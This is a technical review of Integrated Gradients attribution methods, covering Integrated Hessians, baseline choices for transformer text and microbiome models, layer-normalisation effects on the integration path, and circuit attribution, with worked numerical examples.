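In *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that IG fails to capture synergy, where two inputs have an effect only in combination, and redundancy, where both carry the same information.

This is half right for synergy. IG includes joint effects in its scores, as it did when it divided the 6 from S × A into 3 and 3. But the scores don't show that the 6 was a joint effect, because two separate effects of 3 each would produce the same scores.

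Amit and colleagues propose dividing the information about a model's output into four parts: what only the text provides, what only the image provides, what both provide, and what is available only from the two together. This is more informative than a pair of shares. However, their final contribution score is each input's unique information divided by the total unique information, so it again leaves out the other two parts. In their tests, each input scored about 50% whether the two were added or multiplied. The score also has no sign, and it is undefined for XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, because neither input provides unique information.

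#### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extend IG itself. The IG score of feature i depends on the input, so one can treat it as a function and apply IG to it a second time. The result, Γᵢⱼ, describes how much feature j contributed to the score of feature i. For two different features it is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × [∂²F(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ] dα dβ.

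The second derivative measures how the gradient for one feature changes as the other increases. A table of these second derivatives for all pairs is called a Hessian, which gives Integrated Hessians its name. Each feature has a self-score, Γᵢᵢ, which is its IG score minus its interactions with all other features. All the self-scores and interactions add up to the change in output from the baseline, which is the method's form of completeness.

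Janizek and colleagues illustrate Integrated Hessians with XOR, which the smooth function F = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ matches at all four inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives both features zero at the input (1, 1), just as it does when both are off. The mixed second derivative is −2 everywhere and the average of αβ is 1/4, so Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ are both −0.5. The self-scores are both +0.5. The total is still 0, but the separate scores show that each input raised the output and that their combination cancelled the effect.

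The sizes of these numbers are harder to interpret than their signs. For F = x₁x₂ at the same input, Γ₁₂, Γ₂₁ and the two self-scores are all 0.25. One would expect self-scores of zero, because neither feature has any effect without the other, but half of the joint effect ends up in them. Janizek and colleagues call the self-score a feature's main effect after subtracting its interactions, which is misleading in this case.

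The signs of the interactions can still explain a good deal. Given the sentence "this movie was not bad", a small version of BERT was 98.2% confident that the review was positive. The word "bad" had a negative score, but its interaction with "not" was positive. A simpler network, which was 97.6% confident that the review was negative, showed mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". The BERT model also had positive interactions between several negative adjectives about the same film, because a second insult adds less than the first, so the pair is less negative than the two words' separate effects added together.

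#### What it costs

With d features there are d² entries to compute. Janizek and colleagues found that about 50 points along the path were enough for most problems and that fewer than 300 were always enough in their tests, with larger models needing more. The method also relies on second derivatives. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the method would find no interactions. The solution is to replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, when computing the explanation. This doesn't require retraining. BERT's activation function, GELU, is already smooth.

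For the gut model, the full calculation is out of reach. Its 1,662 species tokens have 512 coordinates each, or 850,944 in total, so the Hessian has about 724 billion entries. Storing it at four bytes per entry would take 2.9 terabytes, for one point on the path of one sample. Nelson therefore suggests calculating one number per pair of species:

Γᵢⱼ = ΔAᵢᵀ × [∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × (∂²F / ∂Aᵢ∂Aⱼ) dα dβ] × ΔAⱼ,

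where ΔAᵢ is the displacement A − A₀ for species i. Nelson leaves the experiment to future work.

Software can compute this without storing the Hessian. At each point on the path, it multiplies the gradient for species i by ΔAᵢ, sums the result, and differentiates the sum. One pass gives the second derivatives needed for the interactions of species i with all the others. Covering every species at 50 points would take 83,100 passes per sample, compared with a few hundred for ordinary IG. The source-derived baseline needs fewer passes because an absent species has zero displacement and therefore no interactions. If 100 species are present, 5,000 passes are enough.

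Someone who is interested in only one pair of species can do without second derivatives. It takes four runs of the model: one with both species at their actual abundances, one with each of them reset to zero, and one with both reset. The interaction is

F(both present) − F(only i present) − F(only j present) + F(neither present).

For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) this gives 1, the whole joint effect, and for XOR it gives −2. In Integrated Hessians, Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ add up to only half as much, 0.5 and −1, because the other half goes into the self-scores. The four runs measure the interaction while all other species stay at their actual abundances, so the result could differ in another sample.

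## What did signed scores show in a transformer that reads gut bacteria?

In *BiomeGPT*, Medearis, Zhu and Zomorrodi (2026) used attention to explain their model's predictions. They pretrained the model on more than 13,300 gut samples from healthy people and people with 31 diseases. They hid the abundances of a quarter of the species present in each sample, and the model learned to predict them from the rest. After fine-tuning it to recognise disease, they ranked species by their [CLS] attention weights and listed the top species for each category of disease. In their view, the attention patterns reveal "biologically plausible microbial signatures".

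Other microbiome models come with similar rankings. *MGM as a Large‐Scale Pretrained Foundation Model for Microbiome Analyses* averages the attention weights over all layers and heads, then adds up the attention each genus receives. *ATOMIC*, which describes a model that predicts atopic dermatitis from gut microbes, warns that its attention scores are "non-directional": a high score doesn't show whether a microbe is unusually common or unusually rare in the sample. It also doesn't show which class the microbe supports.

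### Nelson's experiment

In August 2026, Nelson tested whether IG could supply the missing signs. Nelson pretrained the rebuilt model, which had 1,662 species tokens, on about 27,000 stool samples from a public repository, again by hiding abundances. Nelson then fine-tuned it on 4,000 samples from people with inflammatory bowel disease and 4,000 from healthy people. The model was about 93% accurate on validation samples.

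The output to explain was the disease logit minus the healthy logit, and the baseline was the source-derived one, with every abundance at zero.

Nelson reports scores for 7,382 of the 8,000 samples (92%). The analysis covers only true positives (patients classified as ill) and true negatives (healthy people classified as healthy). These are apparently all the samples the model classified correctly, including those it was trained on.

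Individual scores ranged from −32.77 to 36.83. For comparison, a 99.9% probability of disease corresponds to a margin of about 6.9. Unless the samples with the most extreme scores also had very large margins, the scores of other species must have cancelled most of those extreme scores.

The average scores are much smaller, at 0.0027 for true positives and −0.0045 for true negatives. If these averages include all 1,662 tokens, even the absent species that score zero, the scores in a sample add up to about +4.5 on average for true positives and −7.5 for true negatives.

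Nelson notes that these signs agree with the choice of output, but that agreement was almost guaranteed. Every sample has the same baseline, because setting all abundances to zero leaves the same 1,662 tokens whatever the sample contained. By completeness, the scores for a sample x add up to F(x) − b, where b is the margin at that baseline. F(x) is positive for every true positive and negative for every true negative. The averages therefore have the expected signs unless b is above the average margin of the true positives or below that of the true negatives. A method that divided F(x) − b among the species at random would produce averages with the same signs.

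### Highly attended species that favoured "healthy"

Nelson compares IG scores with attention weights, first in one patient's sample that the model classified as diseased with a probability of 99.9%. Among ten scarce or absent species, *Anaerotruncus colihominis* had the largest attention weight, but *Clostridium* sp. CAG 58 had the largest IG score. The five absent species still received some attention, but their IG scores were exactly zero. Among the ten most abundant species, IG separated those that pushed the prediction towards disease from those that pushed it towards health.

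Nelson ranked species across all samples by attention and by average IG score, excluding the least abundant 5% of species. The two most attended species, *Staphylococcus epidermidis* and *Collinsella massiliensis*, both had negative scores. Of the 15 most attended species, four were among the 15 with the strongest scores for "healthy" and only one was among the 15 with the strongest scores for "disease". If IG's signs are right, treating the attention ranking as a list of disease markers would get several species backwards.

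Attention still picked out some of the species with large IG scores. Its overlaps of four and one with the IG lists are far more than chance would produce, since two random lists of 15 out of roughly 1,600 species would share 0.14 species on average. This is in line with Wiegreffe and Pinter's evidence that attention contains information about importance. But ten of the 15 most attended species were on neither IG list, so the two methods also differ a good deal on which species matter.

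Nelson adds a third ranking, by path-averaged gradient, which moves up scarce species that the model is sensitive to. This ranking is not entirely independent of observed abundance, although Nelson describes it that way, because the observed abundance determines where the path ends.

### Scores at different abundances

Nelson also plots IG score against abundance for four species, with one point per sample. Some species have scores of the same sign at every abundance, while others have both positive and negative scores. The scores generally get larger as abundance rises, which Nelson expects because the displacement is larger.

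The spread of scores at a single abundance is more revealing, because it is good evidence that the model combines species. Two samples with the same abundance of a species have the same token for it, and that token follows the same path from the baseline. Any difference between the token's two scores must therefore come from the other species in the samples, apart from numerical error. If the model added up a separate contribution from each species, all the points at one abundance would coincide. The spread doesn't identify which species interact. To find that out, Nelson proposes Integrated Hessians.

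The points in these plots come from different people, so the plots are not response curves and don't show how the model's output would change if the abundance of a species changed in one person. To measure that, one could take a single sample, move one species through all the abundance bins and record the margin each time. This would take about 50 runs of the model, one for each bin.

The ten most abundant species in the patient's sample fall two in each bin, from bin 50 down to bin 46. This pattern suggests that each bin holds about the same number of species from a sample, rather than covering a fixed range of abundance. If so, the horizontal axis of the plots shows where a species ranks in its own community, and the same bin could stand for quite different amounts in two people.

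### When a missing species is the evidence

A zero score for an absent species sounds like an advantage over attention, but the model may use the absence as evidence. Suppose that its margin is

F = 2 − 3p + q,

where p is 1 if a protective species is present and q is 1 if a harmful species is present. Otherwise they are 0. The baseline has neither species, so b = 2.

| Species present | Margin | Score of protective species | Score of harmful species |
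|---|---|---|---|
| Protective only | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Neither | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful only | 3 | 0 | +1 |

In the second sample, the model gives an 88% probability of disease, yet every score is zero. In the third, only the harmful species has a nonzero score, but removing it would lower the margin only from 3 to 2, while adding the protective species would lower it from 3 to 0. The scores satisfy completeness in all three samples, but IG explains only the difference from b, and b already includes the evidence from the missing species.

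Scarce species cause a similar problem. Suppose a protective species usually scores −3 in healthy people but only −0.5 in a patient who has little of it. The −0.5 looks like weak evidence for health, although the shortage may be the main reason the model predicted disease.

How much this matters in Nelson's model depends on b, which Nelson does not report. The average margin is b + 4.5 for true positives, which must be positive, and b − 7.5 for true negatives, which must be negative. So b lies between −4.5 and 7.5, and the model could give an empty sample anything from about a 1% to a 99.9% probability of disease. If the average margins were equally large in both groups, b would be 1.5, and the model would give an empty sample an 82% probability of disease. Running the model once on an empty sample would give b, and a report of the scores should include it.

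Knowing b doesn't show which missing species matter, because b is the same for every sample. One way to find out is to add absent species to a sample one at a time, each at an abundance typical of healthy people, and measure how far the margin falls. This takes one run per species. The path-averaged gradient gives a quicker estimate, since it generally isn't zero for an absent species. Its dot product with the step from the zero-abundance vector to the lowest-bin vector approximates the effect of adding a trace of the species.

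A different baseline can also give absent species a score. With the first sample in the table as the baseline, the third sample's margin is 4 higher. The protective species scores +3 for being absent, and the harmful one scores +1 for being present. *Global compositional and functional states of the human gut microbiome* shows this kind of evidence in another type of model, a random forest, for 16 diseases. It uses SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, and gives a species a negative value if a lower abundance makes the model more likely to predict disease. In Nelson's scores, a negative sign instead means that the species' abundance in the sample favoured "healthy".

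### Which tests are missing?

Nelson also tried a baseline in which every token is a zero vector. In preliminary runs with the same integration settings, the source-derived baseline had a substantially smaller convergence gap. Nelson gives no figures and leaves a systematic comparison to future work.

The result is plausible, because only the species present in a sample move from the source-derived baseline, while all 1,662 tokens move from the all-zero one. It has more to do with computing time than with what the scores mean. A proper test would use the same samples and several step counts for both baselines, and report each gap as a percentage of the change in output. It should also check that individual scores stop changing as the number of steps grows, because the gap is a net error, and mistakes of opposite sign in different species can cancel.

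#### Samples from other studies

Nelson did not test the model on an external dataset, and says that its validation accuracy should not count as evidence that it would work in other clinical settings. Results for BiomeGPT suggest how much accuracy can drop on external data. An early version, described by Medearis (2025) in *A Transformer-Based Foundation Model for Human Microbiome Analysis*, told healthy from diseased samples with 83.7% accuracy in cross-validation and 74.9% on 927 external samples. Medearis and colleagues report 85.1% and 76.2% for the later version.

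This affects the attributions too. If most of the patients' samples came from different studies than the healthy ones, the model's predictions could partly depend on how each laboratory collected and processed its samples. IG would then give accurate scores for a rule that has little to do with disease. This is worth checking because *Staphylococcus epidermidis*, which lives mainly on human skin and seldom in the gut, was scored as some of the strongest evidence of gut health.

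One could check this by leaving whole studies out of training and seeing whether the same species get the same signs in samples from those studies. *Modeling microbiome-trait associations with taxonomy-adaptive neural networks* ran a similar check on another microbiome model and found that its attributions were consistent across different splits of the data. It also found strong agreement between IG, DeepLIFT and SHAP, but this is weaker support because methods that use the same baseline can all miss the same evidence.

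Zhang, Kang and Ning (2026), in *Foundation Models for Microbiome Research*, recommend testing microbiome models for stable interpretations and for robustness to extra zeros in the data. The second test is especially relevant here because a scarce species can be recorded as zero when the laboratory sequenced too little DNA to detect it, and Nelson's baseline treats that zero as a true absence. One could set some of the scarcest species to zero at random and see how much the other scores change.

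#### Removing species

The most important missing test is to remove a species and check whether the sign of its score predicts the effect. IG's signs did only slightly better than random signs when Liu and colleagues tested them on two transformers for images and text, so there is little reason to assume they are reliable in this model.

The gut model is better suited to such a test than a text model, because a gut sample with one species removed is still fairly ordinary, whereas deleting a word often produces a sentence that nobody would write. For each species present, one would replace its abundance vector with the zero-abundance vector and run the model again. The margin should fall if the species had a positive score and rise if it had a negative one. One should then compare the share of correct signs with the share expected from random signs, ideally in samples from studies that the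 model hasn't seen.

Some disagreement would be normal, as with x₁ − 1.5x₁x₂, because the plots show that species interact in this model. Removing the highest-scoring species in groups would help show whether the ranking is still useful. Repeating the test with species ranked by attention would show whether IG improves on the method it is supposed to replace.

Agreement with known biology can't replace these tests. In a forum post on *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, a researcher describes 37 analyses of scGPT and Geneformer, two transformers for single-cell data. Removing the attention heads that best matched known gene regulation harmed the models least. A list of plausible gut species could likewise contain many that hardly affect the prediction.

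## What should stand for "no information" in a transformer?

The gut model has a learned vector for zero abundance, which made Nelson's baseline easy to choose. Text transformers usually have no vector that means "no word here", so anyone who applies IG to text has to pick a substitute. The usual candidates are a vector of zeros, the padding token, the [MASK] token, the average embedding and a second prompt. IG attributes the change in the model's output between the baseline and the input, so the attributions mean something different with each candidate.

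| Baseline | Question it answers | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of zeros | How did the output change as the embeddings grew from nothing to full size? | How much of that change happened on inputs that resemble no text |
| Padding token | How does this text differ from a row of filler? | What the model does with filler that it normally ignores |
| [MASK] token | What did the words add, if the model already knew how many there were? | The effect of the text's length |
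| Average embedding | How do these words differ from an average word? | Words whose embeddings are close to the average |
| Contrasting prompt | Why did the model give this output and not the one for the other prompt? | Everything that the two prompts share |

Some researchers treat the baseline as one setting among several. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), a paper on testing explanations of text classifiers, uses eight versions of IG that differ in baseline (two options), step count (100 or 1,000) and whether they use logits or probabilities.

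### Features that match the baseline

IG assigns zero attribution to any feature that equals its baseline value. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline for image classifiers, so black pixels always score zero. In a photograph of a black cat, the blackest parts of the fur get no attribution, however much the classifier relies on them.

Other features get that credit instead. Consider a simple edge detector,

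F = x₂(1 − x₁),

where x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The output is 1 when the first pixel is black and the second is white. IG explains this output differently with each of three plain baselines:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of the black pixel | Score of the white pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
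| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The detector depends on both pixels, but a black or white baseline gives attribution to only one of them. The grey baseline avoids this problem here, though it would give zero attribution to any grey pixel.

In text, the blind spot mostly affects special tokens. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a software tutorial, explains the predictions of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Its baseline replaces ordinary words with [PAD] but keeps special tokens, so [CLS] always scores zero. This is sensible for [CLS], which is in every input. But the tutorial also keeps [UNK], the token for words outside the vocabulary. One of its film reviews contains the phrase "his performance was quite [UNK]", and [UNK] would score zero however much it affected the prediction.

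A token close to the baseline also gets a small score unless the model is very sensitive to it, because its score can't exceed the length of its displacement from the baseline times the length of its path-averaged gradient.

### The case for the zero vector

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the zero vector for text. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms (lengths), which makes the zero vector the limiting case of an unimportant word. They acknowledged that the zero vector isn't a valid input to a text model. The text models in their paper were not transformers, so the argument needs to be checked for transformers.

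A recent measurement counts against the 2017 argument that unimportant words have short embeddings. In *Lost in Interpolation*, Nigam, Bansal and colleagues (2026) plotted the norm of every token's embedding against how common the token is, using a small transformer that writes text by filling in masked tokens. The norms were almost the same across four orders of magnitude of frequency rank. If the argument held for this model, very common tokens such as "the" and "of" should have shorter embeddings than the rest. This is only one model, and frequency is an imperfect measure of importance, but the result shows that the argument doesn't hold for transformers in general.

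Sundararajan and colleagues also advise choosing a baseline where the output is near zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself instead of a difference. This is convenient, but it doesn't make the baseline neutral. A model could have a logit margin of zero because it has no evidence or because a strange input has opposing effects that cancel out. Reporting the output at the baseline is just as informative and doesn't restrict the choice of baseline.

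*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no discernible pattern in its IG scores and speculated that the zero baseline was the main cause.

### What layer normalisation does to the path

Transformers repeatedly normalise their vectors, and this can make most of the path from zero uninformative. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean μ of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation σ:

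LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β.

The vectors γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On the path from zero to x, the model receives αx. Multiplying x by α multiplies both x − μ and σ by α, so

LN(αx) = γ ⊙ r(α) × (x − μ)/σ + β, with r(α) = α / √(α² + ε/σ²).

Only r(α) changes along the path. It equals 0.71 at α = √ε/σ, 0.95 at three times that value and 0.995 at ten times. The normalised vector hardly changes after that, so nearly all of the change happens close to the baseline, where evenly spaced steps may miss it.

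How serious this is depends on ε. Suppose that σ is 0.1 and the output is proportional to r. With ε = 10⁻⁵, a common setting, √ε/σ is about 0.03. The sum from the original IG paper then recovers 68% of the change in output with 50 steps, and 97% with 500. BERT uses ε = 10⁻¹², which makes √ε/σ 0.00001. The first of 50 steps, at α = 0.02, is far above this value, so the sum recovers almost none of the change.

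Seldon's tutorial uses a different rule, Gauss-Legendre integration, which places more points near both ends. With 50 points, the first is at about α = 0.0006, which is close enough to the baseline for ε = 10⁻⁵ but not for 10⁻¹². In either case, the problem would show up in the convergence gap.

This is a calculation, not a measurement, and it applies fully only when normalisation acts directly on the whole vector that IG is scaling:

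- BERT normalises the sum of the word, position and segment vectors before its first layer. The calculation fits if one scales this whole sum from zero. If only the word vector shrinks, the position vector stays, and the direction of the sum changes along the path. If IG starts after this normalisation, as in Seldon's tutorial, it isn't on the path at all.
- Models such as Llama normalise a copy of each vector before the attention step and then add the result to the original. They use a variant that divides by the root mean square of the entries, which behaves in the same way. The calculation fits the copy but not the original, which still shrinks with α.

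In the second case, the first attention step at α = 0.1 may produce an output of nearly normal size, which the model then adds to a vector at a tenth of its normal size. No text produces this mismatch. The model's output can keep changing along the path, but the mismatch causes part of that change.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Nelson found that an all-zero baseline left a larger convergence gap than the source-derived one, which fits the calculation but has other possible explanations. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared four baselines in a RoBERTa model, a close relative of BERT. The zero baseline's error was among the smallest and levelled off at about 300 steps. A simple direct test would be to run a model at several values of α and record the normalised vectors.

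### Zero baselines in large language models

The strongest criticism of the zero baseline comes from *Jacobian Scopes*, which proposes rival methods based on a single gradient. It uses IG to explain why Llama 3.2 predicts the word "liberal" after a prompt that mentions Columbia. With a baseline of zero vectors, IG gives large scores to the first few tokens, and "Columbia" no longer stands out.

To find the reason, the paper plots the gradients at several points on the path. At about α = 0.01, they are concentrated on the earliest tokens and fall roughly exponentially with position, which the paper attributes to the attention sink at the start of the text. Halfway along, the largest gradients are often on words such as "and". The pattern resembles the one for the actual prompt only near the end of the path. The gradients near α = 0 are also large, so they dominate the average.

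Normalisation may explain part of this. It divides by √(α²σ² + ε), so the gradient for the embedding can grow as α falls, by up to ten times at α = 0.1. Most of this extra gradient is at right angles to the embedding, so it cancels in the sum of the coordinate scores. But *Jacobian Scopes* takes the norm of those scores, in which positive and negative values don't cancel. A signed sum might therefore look less distorted, though the inputs would still be strange.

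The paper also reports removal tests on six language models and two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating from German. The tests replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors and measured how much the log-probability of the correct word fell. The most useful comparison is with gradient × input, which is IG with a zero baseline evaluated only at the last point on the path. IG did worse in six of the twelve combinations of model and task, about the same in five and better in one.

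These results depend on what replaces the removed tokens. The paper repeated the test with padding tokens, and the following table gives four of the twelve combinations (a larger drop is better):

| Model and task | Gradient × input, zeros | IG, zeros | Gradient × input, padding | IG, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, last word | 1.12 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, last word | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.81 | 1.80 |
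| Gemma 3 1B, last word | 1.56 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 4B, translation | 1.17 | 1.34 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

With padding tokens as the baseline, IG's large deficit on the smaller Gemma model disappeared, but IG also lost its only win. Gradient × input was clearly better in both tests only on the two Llama models.

*Jacobian Scopes* shows that IG with a zero baseline, 20 steps and unsigned scores does badly on some language models. This is too narrow to support its conclusion that IG performs poorly for language models in general. Other work on language models has needed hundreds of steps, far more than 20. The baseline also set the first token to zero, although the model relies on that token as a sink. Keeping that token fixed, as Seldon's tutorial does with [CLS], might remove some of the distortion.

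### Padding and [MASK] tokens

Padding lets a model process texts of different lengths together. *AD-KD* (2023), which trains small language models to match the attributions of larger ones, uses [PAD] as the baseline because it usually has no influence on the prediction. But [PAD] has no influence because the software normally supplies an attention mask that stops other tokens from attending to it. Seldon's tutorial keeps the original text's attention mask for the baseline, so the model does attend to the [PAD] tokens that replace the words, unlike in normal use.

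Two papers that prefer [MASK] to [PAD] give nearly opposite reasons. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that the embedding of [PAD] is untrained, so it could happen to be close to some words and far from others, whereas [MASK] has learned to replace any word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) suspects that training did change [PAD] and made it less neutral. Either could be true, depending on the model. The second paper also measured the output at both baselines for different text lengths:

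| Number of tokens | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with [MASK] | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Output with [PAD] | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

[MASK] meets the near-zero criterion better for all but the shortest texts. The table also shows that the baseline's output depends on length. IG explains only the change from that output, so the scores leave out any effect of length on the baseline. The scores of a short review and a long one therefore measure changes from different starting points.

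Aghababaei and colleagues reached a different conclusion. Their RoBERTa model rates agency, or how strongly a text is about pursuing goals. For the baseline, they kept the special tokens and replaced everything else with zeros, [MASK], [PAD] or the average embedding. They tested the resulting scores on tweets, film reviews and personal stories by removing the highest-scoring words and, separately, by removing all the others.

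[MASK] performed slightly but consistently worse than the other three baselines, which were about equal. Yet it had the smallest integration error, followed by zero, which again shows that a small convergence gap doesn't guarantee useful scores. The zero baseline also gave the output closest to zero at most text lengths, so they chose it. But they ranked words by the absolute value of their scores, so these tests don't show which baseline gets the signs right.

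[MASK]'s uneven record as a baseline may come from how these models were trained. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT by selecting 15% of the tokens for prediction and replacing most of those with [MASK], so BERT learned to handle [MASK] among many ordinary words. A baseline with every word masked is quite different from those inputs, and a model fine-tuned to classify reviews may not have seen [MASK] since its original training. [MASK] also marks a word for the model to predict, not the absence of a word.

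Many models that generate text from left to right have no [MASK] token, and their padding tokens differ. According to *Jacobian Scopes*, Llama has a separate padding token, while Qwen pads with its end-of-text token. A padding baseline for Qwen would therefore compare the prompt with a sequence of repeated end-of-text tokens.

### A model that trains on missing words

Some models do learn to represent a missing word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion language model from Guide Labs. It generates text by starting with [MASK] tokens and filling them in over several steps.

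During training, the software divides each text into blocks and picks a random masking rate between 0 and 100% for each block. It replaces tokens with [MASK] at that rate, and the model learns to predict the originals. Steerling-8B is therefore trained with [MASK] at every position, in blocks that range from intact to fully masked. This training is a much better basis for using [MASK] as a baseline than BERT's. Madsen and colleagues call [MASK] a learned representation of "no information at this position" and use it as the baseline for IG.

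They also write that IG follows "a path of states the model was trained on". This is true of the two ends but not of the points between them. If 0 stands for [MASK] and 1 for the actual token, a three-token text in training might be (1, 0, 1) or (0, 0, 1), where each position is either masked or intact. Halfway along the IG path, the model instead receives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where each vector is an equal blend of [MASK] and the actual token.

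*Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Hersche, Moor-Smith and colleagues, 2025) confirms that such blends are new to a standard masked diffusion model, which normally either keeps [MASK] at each position or replaces it with a word. The paper proposes blending [MASK] with the model's most likely guesses, and trains the model further so that it can use the blends.

In a model of this kind, Nigam and colleagues found that the embedding of [MASK] was at an angle of about 73° to the average of the model's top guesses, and that all token embeddings had similar norms. The midpoint of a straight line between two vectors of equal length at that angle is about 20% shorter than either vector. Layer normalisation would largely restore the length, but the midpoint's direction would still match neither [MASK] nor a word.

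They then continued training with blends made in two ways, along a straight line and along an arc that keeps the length constant. After 7,000 steps, the average weight on the guesses was only about 0.03 for the straight line and 0.056 for the arc, so even these models mostly received blends very close to [MASK]. Both methods improved the generated text, the arc more so. Neither experiment involved Steerling-8B. A model may well handle blends sensibly without having trained on them, but this needs to be tested because training with masks doesn't guarantee it.

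One test would compare the output halfway along the path with the average output for texts with a random half of their tokens masked. The Shapley-Shubik method would instead avoid blends by switching tokens from [MASK] to their actual values one at a time. Steerling-8B was trained on such mixtures of input and baseline, so the usual objection that they are unfamiliar to the model doesn't apply.

Madsen and colleagues define a token's attribution as the drop in the output logit when [MASK] replaces only that token, which is ablation, but they compute it with IG. Their IG formula describes the path of one token and doesn't make clear whether the others move too. If the others stay fixed, the IG score equals the ablation score by completeness, and one extra run of the model would give the same number. If all the tokens move together, the two scores can differ whenever tokens interact, as they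 did for x₁x₂ − x₃.

### Averages and contrasting prompts

An average is a natural reference for measurements such as income or blood pressure, because a person could usually have the average values. It makes less sense for categories. In the hiring example, nine out of ten applicants were male, so the average for that feature is 0.9, a value no applicant has.

The average of all the word embeddings has a similar problem, since it isn't the embedding of any word. It is also shorter than a typical embedding, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. If all embeddings had the same length and the average cosine between them were 0.1, the average of a large vocabulary would be about a third as long as each one. Layer normalisation would scale it up to normal size, so the model would process it as a strong signal for whatever all words have in common, not as a weak or missing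 word. In tests by Aghababaei and colleagues, the average embedding ranked words as well as the zero vector did, but for long texts its baseline output was the furthest from 0.

A contrasting prompt avoids some of these problems because the baseline is a real text. Take "Wonderful acting, dull plot." with the baseline "Wonderful acting, superb plot." If the margins are 0.5 and 4, IG gives "dull" a score of −3.5 and every other word zero. This explains why the first review got a lower score than the second, but not how "wonderful" affected the score, because both reviews contain it. With "Awful acting, dull plot." as the baseline, "wonderful" would get all the attribution and "dull" none.

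When the two prompts differ in only one token, IG assigns the whole difference in output to that token, so subtracting the two outputs gives the same result. IG becomes useful when the prompts differ in several places. The prompts also need to have the same number of tokens, or at least a sensible way to pair them up. Both ends of the path are now real texts, but the points between them are still blends of the two. Averaging over several contrasting prompts, or using a curved path, may help with some of these problems.

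### Baselines inside the network

IG can also be applied to the vectors inside a model, for example to measure how much one layer contributes to the next. A baseline of zero turns a component off, while the average over many inputs keeps its output typical. The average is often closer to a normal state, but a nonlinear layer generally doesn't map its average input to its average output. If a ReLU receives −1 for half of the inputs and 1 for the other half, its average input is 0, which gives an output of 0, but its average output is 0.5. If each layer's baseline is its own average, the attribution totals for successive layers therefore won't match. Zero baselines have the same problem wherever a layer turns a zero input into a nonzero output.

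Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, compared baselines inside the smaller BERT on 1,700 sentences. They applied IG separately to each layer's attention step and to the small network that follows it, combined the results, and measured their distance from the result of applying IG to the whole layer at once.

The small network's baseline made almost no difference. Starting the path at zero instead of the attention output changed the distance by at most about 0.001. The baseline for attention mattered more, and the best results came from giving every token the vector of the token whose output was being explained. With the same baseline for the whole layer, the distance was 0.214.

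The blind spot is extreme with this baseline, because a token's contribution to its own next vector is always zero. Suzuki and colleagues replaced that zero with an estimate based on either the zero baseline or the attention weights. When they used the zero-baseline estimate for both attention and the whole layer, the distance was 0.784. They warn against comparing distances across different whole-layer baselines, since the scale changes too. Still, the 0.214 may be low partly because both calculations leave out the same contribution. The test also measures only whether two IG calculations agree, not whether either one predicts the effect of changing the model's vectors.

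Contrasting prompts solve the problem of layers that don't fit together. If one runs the model on the second prompt and records the vectors in every layer, each layer's baseline follows from the one before it. Researchers use this to find circuits, the sets of connections inside a model that produce a particular behaviour. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), scores the connection from a component u to a later component v in three steps:

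1. It runs the model on both prompts and records how much the output of u differs between them.
2. It runs the model on several blends of the two prompts' embeddings and averages the gradient for the input of v.
3. It multiplies the difference by the average gradient and adds up the coordinates.

The scores are signed, but they lack IG's completeness. The output of u generally doesn't change in a straight line as the embeddings do, and successive connections through the layers can each get credit for the same effect. Completeness matters less for finding circuits, where the aim is to rank connections and test the top ones. In MIB, a 2025 benchmark for such methods, attribution methods of this kind were among the best at locating circuits, along with methods that learn which connections to keep.

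## Do several baselines, or a different path, work better?

Integrated Gradients gives zero attribution to any input feature that matches the baseline, so a single baseline can hide features that matter. Researchers have tried to fix this by averaging over many baselines or searching for a good one. The straight path between two texts also passes through blended embeddings that resemble neither text, so researchers have tried paths that aren't straight.

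*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compared several baselines on image classifiers and examined what each one assumes about a missing feature. Using a blurred copy of the image as the baseline, for example, removes detail rather than colour, so pixels that closely resemble their neighbours get little credit. The paper also tried averaging over baselines. As *BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) points out, no type of baseline came out best.

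### Averaging over real inputs

Expected Gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, uses inputs from a dataset as baselines. It computes the IG scores for each baseline and averages them:

EGᵢ(x) = E[IGᵢ(x, x′)] ≈ (1/n) × Σₖ₌₁ⁿ IGᵢ(x, x⁽ᵏ⁾),

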